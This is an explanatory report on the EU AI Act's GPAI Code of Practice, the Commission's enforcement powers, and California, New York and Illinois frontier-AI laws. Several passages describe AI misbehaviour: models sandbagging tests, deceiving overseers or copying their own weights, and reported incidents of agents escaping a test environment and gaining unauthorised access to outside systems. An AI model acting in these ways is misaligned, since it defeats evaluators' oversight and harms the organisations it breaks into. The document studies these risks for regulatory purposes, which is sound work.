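A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, much as companies promised to do at Seoul. The framework must set out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level that any of the company's models has reached so far.

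The company must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. If a company gives notice on 15 March, for example, it has until 12 April to approve the framework, even if the model won't be ready until the autumn.

Signatories may change their frameworks, but they must record how and why in a changelog that the AI Office can read. They must also review the framework at least once a year while the model is on the market. A signatory could weaken a promise, but the new version would have to remain "state-of-the-art".

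The framework must also name the people responsible for managing risk. A provider can meet this requirement by appointing a senior executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives companies a detailed checklist because this part of the Code needed more explanation.

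The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, it must always examine four:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.* The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack more destructive.
- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.
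- *Cyber offence.* The model could help attackers carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation.* Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes one or more scenarios describing how the model could lead to harm. In a biological scenario, a person with basic laboratory training might use the model to find out why an experiment keeps failing. Testers would therefore measure how well the model solves practical laboratory problems, since a quiz on textbook biology could miss that ability.

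The company also gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as research papers, past incidents and interviews with experts. It uses all this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or numerical ranges for the harm's probability and cost.

### Minimum conditions for the tests

Companies can run quick automated tests during development, but the full assessment before release must meet stricter conditions. Its tests must be free of errors that would distort the results, a good guide to how the model behaves in real use, and repeatable by other researchers.

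The testers must also try hard to bring out the model's full abilities ("elicitation"). Their methods must be at least as good as those of the attackers in their scenarios, and the model must have the tools it is likely to have in use. For instance, if the company expects criminals to connect the model to hacking software, testing it in an ordinary chat window would not be enough. The testers must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly.

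If the company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test them too. The tests must include attacks on the safeguards, such as jailbreaks or further training to remove the model's refusals.

The Code also sets out what the testing team needs:

- *Expertise.* The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable evidence includes a relevant doctorate, a widely used test that a member designed, or three years' work in the field.
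- *Access.* The team must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this extends to the model's written reasoning and internal calculations.
- *Time.* The European Commission gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and test methods.
- *Resources.* The team must have enough computing power, staff and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults that make the model look less capable than it is.

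The 20-day figure is an example, so a company could justify a shorter period for a simple test. The figure is still a useful standard, because a company that allows five days for a new and difficult test will have to explain why that was enough.

### When an outsider must test the model

Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing. The Code requires signatories to test the model themselves and, with two exceptions, to have qualified, independent evaluators test it too.

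The evaluators must know the risk well, have experience of testing models and be able to keep the company's secrets. They must also be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. The Code does not say whether a fee for the work counts as financial dependence. The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice to the AI Office, so their independence depends partly on the company's judgement.

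Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same rules as the company's own team. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission. AISI asks developers for similar access and guarantees, but has to negotiate for them. Companies that sign the Code commit to these terms in advance, although they can still argue about what is "adequate" in a particular case.

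One exception applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must show that:

- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

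The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. That model must either have gone through the Code's full procedure or have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The second option is a possible shortcut, because the older model may never have been fully assessed under the Code.

This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It is unlikely to cover a new flagship, which normally scores higher on benchmarks. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model that has improved at hacking but not at biology could still need an outside evaluation for cyber offence, even if the company can skip one for biological weapons.

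The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce in fields such as biological weapons, so companies may well need this exception. It also gives a company that would rather avoid outside scrutiny a reason to want its search to fail.

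Outside testing must continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic security and confidentiality rules. Except in unusual cases, they may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

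The Commission has started checking whether companies follow these rules. In August 2026 the AI Office asked some providers about their independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that by early November the office had received answers and was analysing them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

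### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Code leaves the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code does not say where these tiers should begin. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to make its decision, and it must add a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail.

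In an invented example, two companies have equally capable models, and both worry that their model could carry out a complete cyberattack by itself. They run the same test on a simulated company network, and each model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts.

Company A has set its high-risk tier at a 50% success rate, with a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so it adds stronger safeguards from 40%. Its model scores below 40% and can go on sale with the usual protections. Company B's model is equally dangerous, but the company has set the same tier at 20%, also with a margin of 10 points, so it must add stronger safeguards from 10%. Its model reaches that level, so before release the company has to add safeguards, such as restricting access to vetted customers, and then assess the risk again.

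Company A's result is also uncertain because the model made only ten attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the company cannot rule out that its model already exceeds even the 50% threshold. Since the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the tests, the AI Office could ask why company A considered a 10-point margin sufficient, or why it did not run the test more times.

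Companies can base their frameworks on a template from METR (2025), which anyone may copy. It has sections on risk tiers, acceptance decisions and similarly safe models. A common template makes frameworks easier to compare, but each company still has to defend its own thresholds.

If a company judges a risk unacceptable, it must not carry on as planned. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access gradually. The rule also applies to further development and internal use, so a company cannot avoid it by postponing the launch.

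On paper, this is stronger than companies' voluntary promises. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes an exception when competitors are close behind, and the Code does not. But a company can still set its thresholds so high that it will seldom have to stop.

### The Model Report

The company records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it reached its decision, and what could make that conclusion wrong. It must also include:

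- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it is supposed to behave;
- all test results that help to explain the systemic risks, with details of how the testers ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out;
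- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason why no outsider took part;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random examples may show that a low score came from refusals or misunderstood instructions. The AI Office can also ask for a larger sample.

The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, so the complete test results may arrive three weeks after customers start using the model. In the meantime, the company must promptly send an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead and any important changes to the wider risks.

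A report may reach the AI Office on launch day and still be on time. The Code does not require the company to wait while officials read it. The AI Office can ask questions or take action later, but by then the model may have many users.

The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company plans a change that would do this, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, is similarly safe, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month. The AI Office must have access to each update within five business days of its internal approval.

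Companies may redact the report only if national security laws require it. This could matter for American developers whose government tests their models in classified settings. If US law prevented a company from disclosing those results, the AI Office might not see some of the most important evidence.

### Incidents and security

Signatories must also watch for serious incidents involving their models, including by checking media reports and giving users a way to report problems. An incident report describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role in them and the company's response. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

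Companies can only report incidents they have noticed, and according to ECO, Virkkunen said that they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In early November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

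For cybersecurity, the company must decide which attackers it needs to defend against. These must include insiders and criminal or other non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and extensive equipment for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. The company must also defend against foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack.

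The Code lists specific protections, such as encrypting the model weights, keeping a register of every copy, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. It also treats the model as a possible insider, so the company must isolate it to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights elsewhere. A company may use different protections if they achieve the same result. The security rules do not apply to a model if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one.

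### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code at the start of August 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI from Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

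Meta has not signed, although it joined the 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 Accord. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi are also missing from the list.

Many signatories are small and may have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that its drafters assumed it would apply to only about five to 15 providers.

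A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has all the duties in Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it follows a European harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that gives companies a legal presumption of compliance for the duties it covers.

A company that stays outside the Code has more freedom to choose its methods, but it must persuade the European Commission that they are adequate. It might argue, for example, that its own staff can test a model well enough without outsiders. That could be difficult, because Virkkunen has described using external experts for very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways.

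### What outsiders can check

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They do not have to publish the full reports, and they may leave out commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish summaries for similarly safe models.

OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety and security practices align with the Code. It also publishes system cards, its equivalent of model cards, with major releases. These documents help outsiders understand the company's approach, but they do not show whether the confidential Model Report is complete.

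Independent researchers have so far concentrated on companies' public documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents, measure by measure, with the third draft of the Code's safety chapter. The comparison can show which requirements had a precedent in the industry before the Code took effect, but not whether a company now complies with the final version.

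*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from established risk management, including practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance, rather than from the Code's requirements, so a company could score poorly without breaking the Code. Because a framework describes only what a company intends to do, a good score would not prove that the company had tested a particular model properly.

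In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised the system's dependence on companies' own statements. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results itself. When the Code appeared, the drafters of its safety chapter had already warned that the Commission's AI safety unit had excellent staff but too few of them, and nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They supported expanding the unit to 100 people.

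## What can the Commission do if a provider falls short?

The European Commission can demand information from a provider, test a model itself, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. It has had these powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December, it had publicly used only the power to demand information.

The AI Office handles most enforcement against GPAI providers. National authorities cannot fine these providers, as the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* (2025) points out. The office can act on its own monitoring or on a tip. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a tool that lets a provider's staff report problems anonymously. The office's general complaints tool does not cover GPAI providers' duties, so ordinary users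 cannot use it to report a breach. The scientific panel can also send the Commission a qualified alert about a model if a simple majority of its members approve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

### Demanding information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission does not have to show that anything has gone wrong. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq explains. A provider that ignores the request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined as much as one that breaks the Act's main duties.

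### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The office may check whether a provider is complying if its answers to an information request were insufficient. The office may also investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground does not require insufficient answers from the provider.

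Article 92 mentions access through APIs and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds access to the model weights, the computers that host the model, and the system's state while it runs, which testers can inspect and change. Testers can get the same access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, and the provider may not impose limits that materially hinder them.

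The provider also has some protection. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, which should be quicker. It must consider each expert's independence, including any contracts with this or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could still reduce the already small number of candidates, because developers that follow the Code of Practice hire evaluators from the same pool of specialists. A provider can object to an expert but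 cannot veto the appointment.

### Requiring changes or a recall

Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. If an open model is recalled, copies that have already been downloaded would remain in use.

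A provider can avoid such an order by offering to reduce the risk itself. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the case. Under the July regulation, it can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, the decision relied on misleading information, or the model's risks change significantly.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU market surveillance law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure and explain how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

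The July regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, so it cannot order them because of the risk alone.

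### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which is 3% of that turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

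The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, which gives companies another reason to sign.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. As a rule, a small group of the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, but they may not share it with the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

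Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He also thought an order to stop using an AI system until its compliance was proven could hurt a company more than a one-off penalty. A developer that sells access to a few flagship models could easily lose more money from several months out of the EU market than from a fine.

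### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates them to Monday 24 August, which is more likely because his firm represents GPAI providers. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, companies may decline a "simple" request, but Mondaq describes requests to GPAI providers as legally binding.

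One set of requests, on security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the first group of cases. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO puts the number of agents at more than 700. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement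 test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Some news reports called this an investigation of the two companies, but Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told ECO in November that the first actions "are always requests for information" and that investigations were a possible later step. In its questions of 6 November, the office also asked both companies which models had caused the incidents and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in the Portuguese newspaper DN.

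By early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no recall and no fine for a GPAI provider. Four months is a short time for a new enforcement system, so this does not show that the Commission is unwilling to go further. But the companies' answers remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers revealed any breaches.

### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes from a test?

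The summer's incidents exposed a dispute about whether the Act applied to models still in testing. Several lawyers conclude that it did not, because its definition of a GPAI model excludes those used only for research and development. In *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament similarly warn that current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research, testing and development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

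The Commission rejects this. One official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the law could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

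The Commission's argument has a weak point, since a model that breaks into computers can affect people in Europe without anyone having offered it for sale there. The Commission's guidelines may provide a better argument, because they treat everything built from the same large pre-training run as one model. If an escaped agent used a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, the provider already had duties for that model, and Article 55 also covers risks from development. This argument would not work for an unreleased model from a new training run. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question if a provider challenged a decision.

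### Staff and scientific advice

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AFP later gave a total of around 125. The two figures may have been counted differently, but neither is evidence of rapid growth. The safety unit is still less than half the size the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

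Those 40 people have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, question providers and prepare any evaluations, while keeping up with new models. Benifei thinks the office has far too few staff for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it needed "far more people and technical expertise". The staff figures don't show how much the office can spend on computing power and outside testers, which would largely determine how many evaluations it could run at once.

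The office can get help from the 60-member scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities. The members, who include Yoshua Bengio, have chosen Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission).

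Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His role is to support model testing and evaluation. The panel and the adviser bring expertise that a small office could not easily hire, but most panel members have other jobs and cannot replace full-time testers.

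### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left the enforcement system for GPAI models mostly unchanged. It did not postpone the August 2026 start of the Commission's powers, and the official text of Article 92 shows no amendments after the reform. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

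The bigger change for developers affects the products they build on their own models. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system", such as a chatbot that uses it. Under the amended rules, the AI Office alone supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. Mondaq explains that the new Article 75a lets the office inspect premises and interview people in those cases. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no such power. So the office may be able to enter a company's building to investigate its chatbot, but has to rely on written requests and technical access to investigate the underlying model.

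### A model that Europe cannot buy

The Commission's powers are weakest when a provider keeps a capable model off the EU market or gives it only to selected partners. For example, Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing from April 2026, most of them American companies. The only known recipient outside the US was AISI, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

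The Commission had to negotiate for access. Its officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to discuss joining Glasswing, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed "productive meetings" with Anthropic. By then the plan was to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to the AI Office (CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*). Anthropic had made an offer, but the terms were still open, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model.

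The deal needed American approval as well as Anthropic's consent. The US government at first opposed giving the model to foreign governments, according to a CNBC report relayed by StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. In mid-June the government also forced Anthropic to suspend the model's successor, Mythos 5, for several weeks. The EU had less trouble with OpenAI, which gave it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

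ENISA finally got access in September, to Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this was five months after the talks began. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that it was three months after the first partners received Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. There is no public record of the AI Office itself getting access to Mythos Preview. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but it does not enforce the AI Act.

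Virkkunen had predicted in June that providers would have to grant access "where necessary" once the office's powers took effect in August. Whether this would have worked for Mythos depends on where Anthropic supplied it:

- If it gave the model to even one business partner in the EU, that could count as placing it on the EU market, even free of charge. The Commission could then use Article 92.
- If it gave the model only to partners elsewhere, it did not have to notify the Commission or send it a Model Report, and the Commission could only ask.
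- If it used the model only for its own research, the exclusion for research would apply, at least until the model escaped.

In the last two cases, the strongest measures in Article 93 would have no effect, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that nobody sells in the EU. The model could still harm Europeans, for example if someone abroad used it to attack a European hospital. Even when a model is on the EU market, American export controls might force its provider to choose between a European fine and breaking American law. An EU official admitted to AFP that trouble over access could arise again.

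### Does enforcement come too late?

Critics object that the Commission can act only once a model is in use. Providers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model, and the full Model Report may arrive three weeks later. If the office then requested information, tested the model and gave the provider time to respond before ordering a recall, the model could have been in use for months, and the provider might have released a successor.

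The Commission can reply that it hears about most large models much earlier. If a provider gives notice of a planned training run on 15 March and releases the model on 1 October, the AI Office has more than six months to ask about its plans. According to the Act's recitals, reproduced by Hannes Snellman, early notice helps the office anticipate a launch and lets providers start talking to it. Providers that follow the Code must also submit their safety frameworks well before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although the dispute about testing makes this power less certain.

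This early warning works best for a model from a new training run. A provider may not have to notify the Commission again about an improved version of a model it has already reported, and the office may first learn the details from an updated Model Report. Leading developers now release such versions every few months. Since the first notice need not include test results, the office must also decide which models to ask about before it knows which are dangerous.

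The Commission could order interim measures to keep a model off the market before anyone in the EU uses it, which answers part of the criticism. But it would have to act quickly and point to an apparent breach. This would be difficult if a provider had run the required tests, reported them honestly and judged a serious risk acceptable. The Commission would then have to show that the judgement itself fell short of what the law requires, even though the Act sets no acceptable level of risk and the Code lets each company set its own.

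The Commission would also need the political will to block an American company's product. Earlier EU fines under other laws had already angered the US government, and the official who spoke to AFP conceded that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against US firms because Europe depends on their technology.

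## What do American state laws require developers to publish and report?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These companies must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and summarise the risks of the models they use internally. None of the three laws requires a particular test or sets a test result at which a model is too dangerous to release.

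California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin a year later. All three laws use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Companies write the rules and the state enforces them

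A legislature could write the safety rules itself, for example by requiring every developer to run a particular test for help with biological weapons and banning the sale of any model that scored above a fixed mark. California's SB 1047 of 2024 partly took this approach by prescribing safety measures. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the later law, SB 53, a "pared-down successor".

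SB 53, which became law in September 2025, lets companies write their own rules but makes those rules binding. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, whereas a company that broke its Seoul commitments risked only criticism. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature explained that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

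*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. AISI's hardened cyber range supports this argument, because two models solved it, contrary to AISI's prediction. A legislature that had written that test into law would already need a harder one. A regulator could update the tests more quickly, but none of the three laws directs an agency to set them.

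The drawback is that each company decides how much to promise, and because the law punishes broken promises, companies have a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. The EU's Code of Practice leaves less room for this. Its signatories also set their own thresholds, but they must examine four named risks and meet minimum conditions for the tests.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes to the model.

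A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic information about each model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework or risk a fine.

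The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
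- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, a model that helps human criminals plan and direct a cyberattack would not normally count, however much damage the attack did. The EU's Code covers that case, as well as large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

### What a developer must publish and what it may keep confidential

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not require the company to hire outside evaluators.

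The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not need the state's permission, so it could drop a pledge to pause development as long as it published a justification. Anthropic dropped such a pledge from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer's report must include the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card can serve as the report if it contains this information. The law requires only summaries,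 so outsiders may learn that a model passed a test without seeing the questions or the scores.

A developer's duty to publish arises when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Releasing a model only to selected partners therefore appears to count. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not, so a company can send an unreleased model to CAISI or AISI without publishing anything.

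Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could therefore learn about a model before any customer has used it. But the office does not receive the model or the full test results, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under California's public records law.

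Developers may remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break this rule.

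### Whistleblowers and fines

Because the state sees little directly, SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

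Employees can sue over retaliation themselves (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This special protection does not cover an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem, although California's general whistleblower law may.

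Only the Attorney General can seek fines for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, but a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity and having to defend its safety record in court.

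### New York adds a supervisor

New York's law changed considerably before it was due to take effect. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

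New York's main addition is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance publisher. California has no equivalent. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update key definitions, but the final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York may therefore be able to respond faster if companies publish frameworks with very little detail. The office would have a harder time requiring particular safety tests, because its rules have to implement a law that requires none.

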